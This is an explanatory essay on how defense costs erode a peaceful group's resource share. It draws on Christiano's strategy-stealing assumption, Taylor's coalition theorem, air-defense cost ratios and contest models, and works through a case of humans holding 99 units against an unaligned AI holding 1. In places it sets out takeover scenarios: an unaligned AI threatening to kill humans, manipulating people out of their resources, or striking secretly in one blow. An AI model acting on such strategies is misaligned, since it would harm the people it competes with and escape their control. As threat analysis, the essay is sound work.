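# Defense spending as a drain on peaceful groups' share of resources

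## Why the cost of defense matters for who ends up with what

Defense spending is the part of a group's output that goes into protecting what the group has. A state's soldiers and a shopkeeper's shutters are examples, and neither would be worth paying for if there were no attackers. Economists and students of war treat this spending as a trade-off between arms and useful goods. Writers on AI safety also consider this trade-off, because some of them hope that humans, who control most of the world's resources today, could keep control of most of them after machines become far more capable than people. Whether that is possible depends partly on the cost of defending those resources.

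Suppose two groups live in one valley. One farms and trades, while the other may farm too but can also raid. In peace, the farmers could harvest 100 sacks of grain a year. Because they cannot watch the far fields, they leave those unplanted and harvest 85. They pay guards 10 sacks in wages, and raiders take or burn another 5, which leaves the farmers with 70. Of the 30 sacks they are missing, only the 10 paid to guards would appear in an account of their defense spending. The other 20 were stolen, destroyed, or never grown because the farmers could not protect them.

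*Go Set a Watchman*, Julian Dyer's post on a World Bank blog, describes residents of Kiambu, Kenya, catching a man who was stealing arrowroots, farmers who give gifts to their neighbors partly as protection against theft, and firms in developing countries that pay for security labor that produces nothing. Production that never happens is harder to see, so Dyer ran a trial to detect it. *The fruits (and vegetables) of crime* (Dyer 2023) reports that trial, which offered subsidized watchmen to randomly chosen farmers. *Farmers and the fear of crime*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials, puts the sample at 585 farmers in 76 villages between 2018 and 2020. Farmers with the offer were 14 percentage points more likely to grow a crop for the first time or to give a crop more land, and their yields rose. Because the offers were random, the difference is unlikely to come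 from richer or bolder farmers hiring more guards. However, the trial concerns petty theft, and because the watchmen were subsidized, it does not show what farmers would have gained after paying the full price of protection.

### Share, burden, adequate defense and balance

A group's *share* is the fraction it controls of all resources and of the lasting influence they provide. A family with 30 of a valley's 100 hectares of farmland has a share of 30 percent. If its neighbors clear another 50 hectares of forest to farm, the family's share drops to 20 percent, although nobody has taken anything from it.

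The *defense burden* is the fraction of a group's yearly output that it spends on security. A workshop that produces 200,000 dollars' worth of furniture and spends 6,000 on a night guard has a burden of 3 percent. The farmers in the valley spend 10 of their 85 sacks, a burden of about 12 percent, but their total loss is 30 percent of what they could have grown. A group can therefore have a low burden and a large loss if it has stopped farming its far fields.

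*Adequate defense* can mean enough security to make attack unprofitable, as when a safe takes more trouble to open than its contents are worth. It can also mean enough to keep losses to a level the group accepts, as when a supermarket budgets for some shoplifting. This looser sense is enough for the argument about AI, with the acceptable loss set very low, because the argument's conclusion is about how much humans keep, not whether anyone ever attacks them.

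The *offense-defense balance* is how far technology, geography and tactics favor the attacker or the defender at given levels of spending. For example, it favors a bicycle thief on a street where a pocket tool opens most locks, but favors the owner if the bicycle is in a garage with a doorman. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, measures the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. In its hypothetical example, a country of plains must spend three times as much to seize half of a mountainous neighbor as the neighbor must spend to stop it. Seizing the whole neighbor might cost only as much as defending it, because the neighbor's small population cannot cover that much ground. A third country with a long, exposed coast might have to spend twice as much as its invader. The balance therefore depends on the particular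 attacker, defender and objective, so a claim that defense is cheap should specify them.

### The argument that humans could keep 99 percent

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that unaligned AI, which pursues goals people do not share, controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. One might hope that at least 99 percent of the universe's resources would then end up serving things humans like, because the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as good at acquiring influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI does.

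Christiano takes this reasoning from Jessica Taylor, who formalized it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Taylor studies games in which each player picks an action and receives a nonnegative share of a fixed total. The games are called "unit-sum" because the shares add up to one. They are also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap payoffs, so no player has an advantage because of who they are. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

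Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, given what the other players are doing. Suppose the opposing coalition has 1/k of the players. The large coalition can split into k − 1 blocks of that same size, each drawing its actions independently from the probability distribution that the opposition uses. All k blocks are then identical in every way that affects payoffs, so each gets 1/k of the total on average, and the large coalition gets (k − 1)/k. With k = 100, the large coalition's share is 99 percent.

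The proof does not require the large coalition to be better organized than the small one, because members of each block need to coordinate only with each other. This matters because, as Taylor observes, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and 99 groups could not keep a shared secret for long.

The theorem guarantees a group only roughly what it started with, and the guarantee increases in steps as the group grows. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the total. A coalition with less than half of the players has no useful guarantee, so the theorem would not protect humans who had already fallen below half. Taylor shows this with a game in which every player names one of many options and only those who name the most popular option get anything. A majority can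 settle on an option at random and take almost everything.

The large coalition also has to know the opposition's policy and be able to copy it. Taylor herself calls this a major problem, because in the real world the right way to gain resources depends on one's situation. For example, a plan that works for the owner of a harbor may be useless to the owner of a mine.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applies the copying step to the real world. For any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, he writes, "there is an analogous strategy that a similarly-sized group of humans can use" to capture a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence that can be put to many different uses later. The assumption says only that an equally good strategy exists. Its name misleads some readers, but it doesn't involve stealing anything, and it isn't advice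 to wait for a rival's move and then imitate it. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, imagines a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants to make paperclips. The utilitarian can do everything the machine does until the machine starts making paperclips.

Christiano does not claim to have proved this. Taylor's theorem covers a symmetric game against an opponent whose policy is known, and Christiano concedes that no clean argument extends it to the real world. He thinks the assumption is plausible enough to serve as a default, but lists eleven ways it could fail. In a reply to comments, he explained that he called it an "assumption" because he meant something one assumes for the sake of argument, for example to show that an AI alignment method would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held.

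Wei Dai, replying to him on the Alignment Forum, thought the assumption was unjustified even as a default. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, and they may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that defers to its users' mistakes will then do worse than a rival with no such users. Dai also suggested treating the assumption as a goal, and asked whether reaching it would be feasible and would get people most of what they want. According to a comment on *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, the argument there likewise depends on assuming that the defender has the attacker's capabilities, and only then derives a minimum for what the better-resourced side can keep.

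### Where defense enters

One of the eleven failures Christiano lists is that people do not solve alignment at all, which would give unaligned AI a cognitive advantage that humans could not match. The cost of defense matters even if they do solve it, because humans have more to protect than a machine does. They need a living environment, and a pandemic or a failed harvest can kill them while leaving a data center running. Christiano notes that an AI could therefore threaten to kill humans, who might have no equivalent threat to make in return. An attacker could also manipulate people into giving up their resources or their values without destroying anything, so a human group has to protect its members from manipulation as well as physical harm.

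A group with strong guards may still have something fragile to defend. Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who pays a security guard to watch over sleeping children. The guard may be as strong as any attacker, but the children are as fragile as before. Similarly, humans could hand their defense to aligned AI and still have human bodies to defend, which he lists among the possible "unique vulnerabilities" of good values. He adds that a group that wants its successors to keep its values must spend resources on preventing drift, while a rival that does not care about drift can use those resources for something else.

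These points bear on Taylor's symmetry condition more than on her fixed total. It is tempting to think the other way around, since guards and burned granaries leave less to divide. But shares of whatever remains still add up to one. If two equal groups each waste a fifth of what they have, each still holds half. The share moves when one side must pay for protection that the other does not need. (Waste can matter indirectly too. Where both sides could be ruined, the side that minds ruin less can make threats that the other side cannot credibly copy.)

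Christiano expects that human preferences will mostly be compatible with defense, though he says he is not confident of this. Compatibility matters because some effective defenses would be unwelcome. People might survive in sealed shelters, with filtered air and strict limits on what they read or hear from outside. If that were the only adequate defense, humans could keep their resources but lose much of what they wanted them for. If modest spending can instead protect people while they live more or less as they please, human fragility adds an expense but leaves the argument largely intact. Christiano thinks this second case is more likely, but he is making a judgment about technology that nobody has built yet.

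Some of Christiano's readers are much less hopeful. One commenter on his post asserts that a hostile group with as little as 0.25 percent of the world's resources would already have a high chance of victory, because current technology heavily favors offense. The commenter gives no calculation for this figure, but the reasoning around it is more useful. A group that can eliminate its opponent in one blow leaves nobody to retaliate, and a group that has kept its existence secret gives the majority no reason to strike first. Another reader replied that the assumption concerns whether a good counter-strategy exists, not whether copying works as a tactic, and a further reply held that Christiano's list already covers the danger. Both replies are fair to the text, but they do not help a majority whose equally good strategy required attacking an enemy before knowing it existed.

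Defense costs can do harm in two ways, which Carlsmith thinks people too often conflate. In what he calls negative-sum dynamics, competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. One of his examples is an arms race in which both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere, so both have a reason to coordinate. In failures of strategy-stealing, competition puts one side's values at a disadvantage, and the other side may not want to stop. He imagines "locust-like" rivals that want only to grow and consume and would gladly build weapons, so no treaty would end an arms race with them.

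The size of a group's defense burden does not by itself determine how much the burden lowers its share of resources. If two groups each produce 100 and spend 20 on arms, both carry a heavy burden, but each still has half of what remains. If one spends 4 and the other 1, both burdens are light, but the first group has 96 of the remaining 195, or a little over 49 percent. That small gap can close or widen depending on what each group does with the remainder, since, as Christiano points out, an actor who invests everything gains on one who does not. The burden a group must carry depends on what attackers can do and what it costs to stop them, while the effect on its share depends on what its rivals spend on defense in the same years.

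## How a cheap attacker sets the defender's bill

Suppose an attacker with yearly output Y(A) spends a fraction a of it on attacks. To cancel each unit of that spending, the defender must spend r units of its own. Canceling an attack here means holding losses to a level the defender accepts, not making the attack unprofitable. The number r is the *cost-exchange ratio*. The defender's bill is r × a × Y(A), and dividing it by the defender's own yearly output, Y(D), gives the defense burden:

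burden = r × a × Y(A) / Y(D)

In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI produces 1 unit a year and humans produce 99. If the AI spends half of its output on attacks, the humans' burden depends on r, the units of defense needed to counter each unit of attack. If r is 10, they must spend 5 units, or about 5 percent of their output. If r is 100, they must spend 50 units, or about 50 percent. At r = 198, defense would take all of their output.

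A rich defender can therefore pay ten dollars to stop every dollar of attack and still have 95 percent of its output for other uses, while the attacker in this example gives up half of its output. The defender's burden is heavier than the attacker's only if r is larger than Y(D)/Y(A), which here is 99. But if the attacker's economy is ten times larger than the defender's, the defender carries the heavier burden whenever r is above 0.1, even if stopping a dollar of attack costs it only 11 cents.

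This is accounting rather than a prediction, because it takes the attacker's spending as given. In contest models, each side chooses its spending with the other's in mind. The calculation also treats r as fixed and assumes one attacker, one target and an unlimited supply of whatever stops the attack. Air and missile defense is a good place to check these assumptions because many of the weapons' prices are public.

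### What a shot costs

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed propeller drone that explodes on hitting its target. Russia now builds its own and launches hundreds of them at Ukrainian cities. C4ISRNET (2026), a defense news site, puts the cost of a Shahed at "as little as $35,000", citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The same article puts a missile for the American Patriot system at over $3 million and one for the medium-range NASAMS system at slightly over $1 million. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives $3.9 million for the PAC-3 MSE, the Patriot missile that US forces fired in large numbers this year. For Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, the Texas Law Review article *Defenses* gives older figures of $30,000 to $50,000 per Tamir interceptor, compared with about $800 for a crude Qassam rocket from Gaza.

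| Defender's weapon | Price per shot | Target and its price | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | Shahed, $35,000 | about 110 |
| NASAMS missile | about $1 million | Shahed, $35,000 | about 29 |
| Iron Dome's Tamir | $30,000–50,000 | Qassam rocket, $800 | 38–63 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 | Shahed, $35,000 | 0.09–0.14 |

The interceptor drone in the last row is new. It is a small aircraft that a pilot on the ground steers into the incoming drone or detonates beside it. Ukraine produced 100,000 of them in 2025, according to C4ISRNET, and by early 2026 they accounted for one in three of the aerial targets Ukraine destroyed and over 70 percent of the Shaheds it brought down over Kyiv.

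A cost-exchange ratio must account for missed shots as well as prices. With a success rate of 60 percent, a $3,000 to $5,000 interceptor costs $5,000 to $8,300 per kill. RazomUA's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"* reports President Zelenskyy's own figure of about $10,000 per Shahed destroyed, which makes r a little under 0.3.

The true figure may be somewhat higher. C4ISRNET also reports that in February interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or roughly one kill in four flights. If no interceptor was reused, each kill cost between $12,600 and $21,000, and r was as high as 0.6. Some of the destroyed drones were probably cheaper than a Shahed, which would raise r further. The price of an interceptor also leaves out the crews and the guidance radar. The commander of one of the most effective units told the site that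 his pilots most needed better radar. Even so, r for this kind of target has fallen from about 85 with a Patriot to below 1 within a few years.

Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* counts at least 57,549 long-range drones that Russia launched at Ukraine between January and October. At $35,000 each, they would have cost Russia about $2 billion, though the real figure is uncertain because many were plywood decoys and others were newer, faster models. Firing one $3 million Patriot missile at each drone would have cost $173 billion. Shooting them all down at $10,000 per kill would have cost under $600 million.

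Ukraine needs a ratio this low because Russia's economy is, according to C4ISRNET, nearly ten times larger. If Russia spent 1 percent of its output on Shahed drones, defending against them would take about 3 percent of Ukraine's output at r = 0.3, and 850 percent at r = 85. Ukraine could therefore never have relied on Patriots to stop Shaheds, however willing its allies were to supply them.

### The ratio moves

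Russia responded to Ukraine's interceptors by turning to jet-powered drones. In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) tracked launches and interceptions week by week and found that Russian activity fell noticeably after May, when the interceptors were most successful. Russia then launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine shot down dropped.

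Speed explains most of this. The first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h, and the Sting, a widely used Ukrainian interceptor, reportedly exceeds 300 km/h, so it can catch a Shahed from behind. *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* (Mukhina, 2026) cites a Ukrainian lawmaker who said that Russia's newest jet drone may reach 1,000 km/h and argued that stopping the fastest drones requires missiles as well as interceptor drones. In October the Ukrainian General Staff said that its forces had stopped nearly 60 percent of one jet model over three months, compared with around 95 percent of ordinary Shaheds earlier. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* adds that fighter aircraft made many of these interceptions and that surface-to-air missiles were in short supply.

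If a jet drone costs twice as much as a Shahed and stopping it takes a $1 million missile, r is about 14. That is much better than 85 but about fifty times Ukraine's ratio in the spring. The ratio may not stay that high, since some of the new interceptors under test have already shot down dozens of jet drones. During the week of 22 to 28 November, Ukraine stopped 77 percent of 1,126 jet drones and 91 percent of the others, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

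Meanwhile, the attacker's budget is growing. Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that, according to Zelenskyy, Russian internal documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Canceling that spending would cost $3.6 billion at r = 0.3 and $36 billion at r = 3, so a defender that plans around this year's ratio could be wrong about next year's bill by a factor of ten.

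### Losses belong on the bill too

The formula includes only what the defender spends, not the damage from attacks that get through. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* found that one-way attack drones were Russia's cheapest way to do damage at long range, even though Ukraine shot down many of them.

Suppose a $35,000 drone does $500,000 of damage if it arrives. If the defender stops 91 percent of drones at $10,000 each, every launch costs it about $9,000 in interceptors and $45,000 in expected damage. For each dollar the attacker spends, the defender spends only about $0.26 on interceptors, but its total cost, including damage, is about $1.50. If 23 percent of drones get through, the expected damage rises to $115,000 per launch. The $500,000 figure is invented, but for any valuable target, the damage from drones that get through will matter more than the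 price of the interceptors.

By the same reasoning, an interceptor is worth firing only if the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds its price. A $50,000 Tamir that hits nine times in ten is worth firing at any rocket that would do more than about $56,000 of harm. The rocket's own $800 price is irrelevant. Stopping a rocket headed for an apartment block is worth many times the price of a Tamir, but there is no reason to stop one headed for an empty field. Iron Dome works this way, as *Defenses* explains, and launches only if a rocket clearly threatens human life. If one rocket in four does, the average ratio of interceptor cost to rocket cost falls from between 38 and 63 to between 9 and 16.

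Iron Dome's reported success rate was 84 percent in 2012 and 91 percent in 2014, although critics contest both figures. Over the same years the rocket barrages grew with each major round of fighting, and *Defenses* suggests that the cost gap may be part of the reason. The expected harm to Israelis still fell considerably. Hamas also put more effort into tunnels, and in 2014 fighters who came through the tunnels killed eleven Israeli soldiers. So even when a defense is well worth its price, the attacker can move to something it doesn't cover, and the defender then has to pay for another defense.

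### Interceptors run out before money does

The United States was a very rich defender in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS estimated that American forces used between 1,060 and 1,430 of their 2,330 Patriot interceptors in the first 39 days. At $3.9 million each, these cost between $4.1 billion and $5.6 billion. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so by the burden formula even the higher figure is negligible, at about one-fiftieth of 1 percent of output.

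Replacement interceptors take about three and a half years to arrive. By late July the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors left, according to CSIS estimates in Stars and Stripes (2026). It also had between 234 and 278 for THAAD, a system that stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, down from 452. The true stockpiles are secret, so the estimates are based on budget documents and reported use, as Fox News points out. At the rate of use in the first 39 days, the remaining Patriots would last three or four weeks. Mark Cancian and Chris Park of CSIS warned that the United States and its partners might have to take more risks with interceptions, because they have no good alternative for stopping ballistic missiles.

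Smaller allies were closer to running out of interceptors. According to a report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which Crosscheck summarizes at second hand, Bahrain had used up to 87 percent of its Patriot missiles, and the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait about 75 percent each. The report also describes signs that Israel was letting some lesser threats through to save its advanced interceptors. Iron Dome follows the same rule, but these interceptors are scarcer, so the decision to fire one depends on the damage a later and more dangerous missile will do if the interceptor is gone, rather than on the interceptor's price.

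A defender has to buy its interceptors years ahead, against an attack whose size it can only guess. Once they run out, more money doesn't help until factories can make more. The US Army has asked for more than $20 billion for Patriot and THAAD interceptors in fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft. Ukraine faces the same production limit. Levytska (2026) reported in *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* that Hanna Hvozdiar, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, said no country can make enough air defense missiles to stop everything Russia launches, which in January alone was more than 6,000 missiles and drones. Cheap interceptors are easier to afford, but they are also much easier to make in bulk, which may matter more in a long war.

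Stocks also matter because a defender may have several enemies, and the costs of defending against each add up. Take a defender with 90 units of output and ten attackers with 1 unit each, all spending half of what they have. At r = 10, the burden is 50/90, or about 56 percent, compared with only 5 percent for a defender with 99 units facing a single attacker of the same size. The sum overstates the problem if the attackers never strike together, since the same radar and crews can face each in turn. But a missile fired at one attacker can't be used against the next. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) makes this point about Asia, where partners of the United States would be exposed in a new war if it had already used up its interceptors in the Middle East.

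### Nitze's test

Cold War planners faced the cost-exchange problem in defending against nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, one American or Soviet interceptor could stop one incoming missile. As *Defenses* recounts, the Soviet Union then developed missiles that carried up to ten warheads and forty decoys. Stopping one such missile could take ten interceptors if the defender could tell the decoys from the warheads, and fifty if it couldn't. The United States deployed a defensive site in October 1975 and shut it down within months because it gave too little protection for its cost.

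President Reagan revived the idea in 1983 as the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included weapons in orbit. His arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, proposed a test for it in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. A defense had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding defense must be cheap enough that the other side has no incentive to add offense. In the burden formula, r must be below 1 for the next unit of attack, whatever it was for earlier units. One more interceptor must therefore cost less than the missile or decoy it cancels, not counting research and radars the defender has already paid for.

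A Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the American system, which would put r between 50 and 100. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* called this claim extreme and held that the ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose the program. Nitze himself thought American technology could not yet pass his test.

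In *A Curious Criterion*, Costlow (2022), a former Pentagon missile defense official, argues that failing the test should never have been enough to rule out a defense. He says the test assumes that the adversary knows the true cost ratio, wants to spend what is needed to beat the defense, can afford to, and does not already believe it can get through. He also notes that nobody applies the test elsewhere. An aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion and a weapon that could sink it costs far less, yet the United States keeps building carriers. And if a shield stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, no sensible person would complain that the interceptors cost more than the warheads.

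He is right about the ten warheads, for the same reason that a Tamir can be worth firing at an $800 rocket. But Nitze was asking whether there would still be only ten warheads after the shield was built. Costlow has a reply for a larger case, a shield that can stop 200 missiles. He says an adversary that sends more than 200 risks making its attack look like the start of a first strike and provoking retaliation. This may well be true of the United States, but the argument depends on the threat of retaliation. A defender with no such threat would have to outbuild the attacker, which it could do only if it were much richer or if r were low.

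### Golden Dome

The same argument has returned with Golden Dome, the American missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Published estimates of its cost differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they are for different systems.

| Estimate | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Program director, 2026 | $185 billion through 2035 | The Pentagon's own design, most of it classified |
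| Congressional Budget Office (CBO), 2025 | Up to $542 billion over 20 years | Space-based parts only, against one or two North Korean missiles |
| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion over 20 years | A notional system that follows the president's order, with a space layer that can engage ten missiles at once |
| Todd Harrison, American Enterprise Institute, 2025 | $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over 20 years | Six example designs, the largest of which would still let some missiles through |

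Harrison's estimate can shift by hundreds of billions of dollars with small changes in how much territory the system covers, how many threats it must handle and how resilient it is, according to Defence Industry Europe's *American Enterprise Institute report warns Golden Dome missile defence project could cost*. The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, rejects the trillion-dollar figures. He told lawmakers that outside groups simply take the cost of an old system and multiply it, NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports. CBO does not claim to have priced his system. Its national security director, David Mosher, told senators in September that the Pentagon's version could cost less if it is smaller, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King*.

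Even if nobody builds what CBO priced, its figures show how much a defender must spend when the attacker chooses the time and place. Suppose raiders in the earlier valley example can strike any of twenty granaries, and a guard post costs twice as much as a raid. If guards cannot get from one granary to another in time, the farmers need twenty posts, and r is 40 instead of 2.

Interceptors in orbit are an extreme case of this problem. They have to hit a missile while its engine is still burning, which lasts three to five minutes, so they must be close by when it launches. But satellites at that height are always moving around the Earth and cannot stay over one country. To have 20 within reach at any moment, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, CBO assumes 7,800 in orbit. Each lasts about five years, so maintaining the fleet for 20 years takes around 30,000 satellites, at an average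 of $22 million each. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* puts the total for this layer at $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. Cheaper rockets would not reduce the total much, because launches account for less than 5 percent of it.

No missile costs anywhere near $74 billion to build, so this layer fails Nitze's test. The burden is still small. Spread over 20 years, CBO's $1.2 trillion is $60 billion a year, about 0.2 percent of American output, and Harrison's most expensive design comes to about 0.6 percent. The United States could afford a very unfavorable cost-exchange ratio against North Korea because North Korea is so poor. It cannot count on this against Russia or China, which CBO says could overwhelm the system with the nuclear forces they already have. China's economy is also large enough that a high r would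 mean a heavy burden for the United States.

Guetlein seems to accept that the ratio is a problem. He has said that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work in the long term and conceded that the space-based interceptors may be too expensive to build, according to Defense One (2026). Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, are planned for a second stage in 2035. The first stage, due by 2028, has a much smaller job than the president's order described. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that it is supposed to deter a limited attack by a rogue state, or a surprise strike on the country's leaders, mostly with equipment the Pentagon already owns.

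## Guns and butter: how much rivals choose to spend

The burden formula does not explain how much an attacker will choose to spend. Economists study this choice with models of *guns and butter*, in which each side divides its resources between arms and useful production. According to *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo published the first such model in 1954, but it had no discernible impact. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer revived the idea with a model in 1988, and the survey presents the version that has since become standard.

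In this version, two sides face each other with no court or police force above them. Each side turns some of its resources, R, into guns, G, and uses the rest to produce goods. All the goods go into a common pot, and the winner of a contest takes the whole pot. Side 1's chance of winning is

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

A formula like this, which turns each side's arms into its chance of winning, is a *contest success function*. The number m is the *decisiveness* of the contest, or how strongly an advantage in arms raises a side's chance of winning. Two sides with equal guns each have a 50 percent chance whatever m is. A side with twice its rival's guns wins 67 percent of the time if m is 1, 80 percent if m is 2, and 59 percent if m is 0.5. One can also think of a higher m as leaving less to luck.

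If both sides are risk-neutral, p₁ can also be read as the fraction of the pot that side 1 gets for certain. Side 1 then keeps a fraction p₁ of its own output and seizes the same fraction of its rival's, so guns in this model serve for both defense and attack. Models with separate goods for attack and defense can give different results, because a side can then protect itself without threatening its rival.

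### Why equal rivals burn half of what they have

Suppose each side starts with resources R, and each unit not spent on guns produces one unit of goods. The pot is then B = 2R − G₁ − G₂, and side 1 expects to consume p₁ × B.

Buying one more gun has two effects on side 1. Its chance of winning rises, at a rate that works out to m × p₁ × p₂ / G₁, where p₂ is the rival's chance. Multiplying this by the pot gives the benefit of the gun. The cost is one unit of goods missing from the pot, but side 1 would have received that unit only if it won, so the expected cost is p₁. Side 1 should keep buying guns until the benefit equals the cost:

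m × p₁ × p₂ × B / G₁ = p₁

Canceling p₁ and rearranging gives

G₁ = m × p₂ × B

The rival expects to take p₂ × B, so each side does best by spending m times what it expects to lose. If m is 1, a side that expects to lose 30 units should spend 30 on guns.

Equal rivals buy equal guns, so p₂ is one half and B is 2(R − G). Substituting these gives G = m(R − G), and therefore

G = mR / (m + 1)

If m is 1 and each side has 100 units, each spends 50 on guns. The pot is 100, and each side expects to consume 50. Without guns, each could have consumed 100.

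Neither side gains by disarming a little on its own. If one side cuts its guns from 50 to 40, the pot grows to 110, but its chance of winning falls to 44 percent and its expected consumption is only 49. If it goes up to 60 instead, it wins more often, but the pot shrinks to 90 and its expected consumption is again 49. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. An agreement to hold just 10 guns each would give both sides 90, but either one could raise its expected consumption to 120 by secretly buying 20 more.

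The share of resources that equal rivals spend on defense rises with the decisiveness of conflict, m. It is one third when m is 0.5, one half when m is 1, two thirds when m is 2, and three quarters when m is 3. When luck plays a smaller part, a small lead in arms gives a larger advantage, so both sides spend more on arms to avoid falling behind.

Rivals can spend this much on guns even if neither attacks. Suppose that fighting would destroy a fifth of the contested goods. With 50 guns each, the two sides can expect 40 goods apiece from a war or 50 apiece from a peaceful division, so both prefer to settle. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if they divide the goods according to their chances of winning, they buy as many guns as they would for a war. Destruction would reduce the goods a gun wins and the goods given up to buy it by the same proportion, so it doesn't change how many guns each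 side wants. The result is an *armed peace*, in which neither side attacks because both stay armed.

The rule for dividing the goods does affect spending, however. Suppose each side instead receives what it would expect from war, plus half of what war would destroy. In the same example, each side's spending falls from 50 to about 44, and if war would destroy half of the pot, it falls to 33. Guns increase only the part of a side's share that depends on war, so they are worth less when war would leave less to win.

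Armed peace may also break down. According to the survey, a victory can change the two sides' positions far into the future, while a settlement only divides this year's goods. A side that cares enough about the future might therefore fight even though settling would leave it better off today.

### The paradox of power

If two sides are equally productive and neither is too poor, the standard model predicts that they buy the same number of guns, even if one is richer. Each side spends m times what its rival expects to take, so side 1's guns divided by side 2's must equal p₂/p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning. If side 1 had more guns, the ratio of guns would be above 1, but side 1 would also be more likely to win, so p₂/p₁ would be below 1. The same contradiction arises if side 2 has more guns, so the two sides must have equal numbers.

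When rivals have unequal resources, the formula for equal rivals still gives the number of guns each side buys, with R replaced by the average of their resources. Suppose one side has 140 units, the other has 60, and m is 1. Each buys 50 guns. The richer side produces 90 units of goods and the poorer side 10, but each expects to consume 50. The poorer side has 30 percent of the resources but expects half of the consumption. Its defense burden is 83 percent of its resources, compared with 36 percent for the richer side.

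Hirshleifer (1991) named this result in *The Paradox of Power*. He argued that a poorer side has more reason to fight hard. A day it spends producing adds little to a pot that already holds mostly its rival's goods, but a day spent on arms gives it a better claim to the whole pot. Hirshleifer used the idea to explain political redistribution from the rich to the poor.

The poorer side gains only in relative terms here. If its property had been secure, it could have produced and consumed 60 units, so the contest leaves it 10 units worse off, while the richer side is 90 worse off. At m = 1, whenever the two sides buy equal guns, the poorer side's share of what remains rises, but it gets less than it could have produced in a world without guns.

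The range has a limit because a very poor side cannot match its rival's guns. The poorer side must have more than a third of the richer side's resources if m is 1, and more than half if m is 2, because both sides want more guns when m is higher. With less, it puts everything into guns and still has fewer than its rival.

Even within that range, exact equality depends on the assumptions that neither side minds risk and that goods from one side can replace goods from the other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that if either assumption fails, the richer side tends to buy more guns and win more often. The paradox may still hold in a weaker form, which Hirshleifer also described, where the gap in consumption is narrower than the gap in resources but does not disappear.

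### Ninety-nine against one

Christiano's starting case, in which humans hold 99 units and an unaligned AI holds 1, is far beyond this limit. The survey does not work through this case, but its formulas are enough to solve it.

With m at 1, the small side puts its whole unit into guns. The large side should then spend what it expects to lose. If it buys G guns, the pot is 99 − G and the small side takes a fraction 1/(G + 1) of it, so

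G = (99 − G) / (G + 1)

This simplifies to G² + 2G = 99, so G = 9. The large side has 9 guns to the small side's 1, so it expects 90 percent of a pot of 90 units, or 81. The small side expects 9. The small side therefore begins with 1 percent of the resources but ends up with 10 percent of consumption, and consumes nine times what it could have produced in peace.

The large side's defense burden is only about 9 percent. It could protect a larger share of the pot, but the number of guns needed rises quickly. Holding 95 percent would take 19 guns and leave it with 76 units to consume instead of 81. Holding 99 percent would take all 99 units, leaving nothing in the pot.

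This is consistent with Taylor's guarantee of 99 percent because Taylor's total is fixed, while the total here depends on how much the players spend on fighting over it. The large side could still get 99 percent by dividing into 99 groups that each copied the small side, but they would all put everything into guns, leaving nothing to share. A large group that cares only about how much it consumes will let its fraction fall to 90 percent, though one that cares about its share of lasting influence would have a reason to spend more than 9.

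The result changes a great deal with decisiveness:

| Decisiveness (m) | Large side's guns | Small side's fraction of consumption | Small side's consumption, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 24% | 20.9 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.9% | 0.8 |

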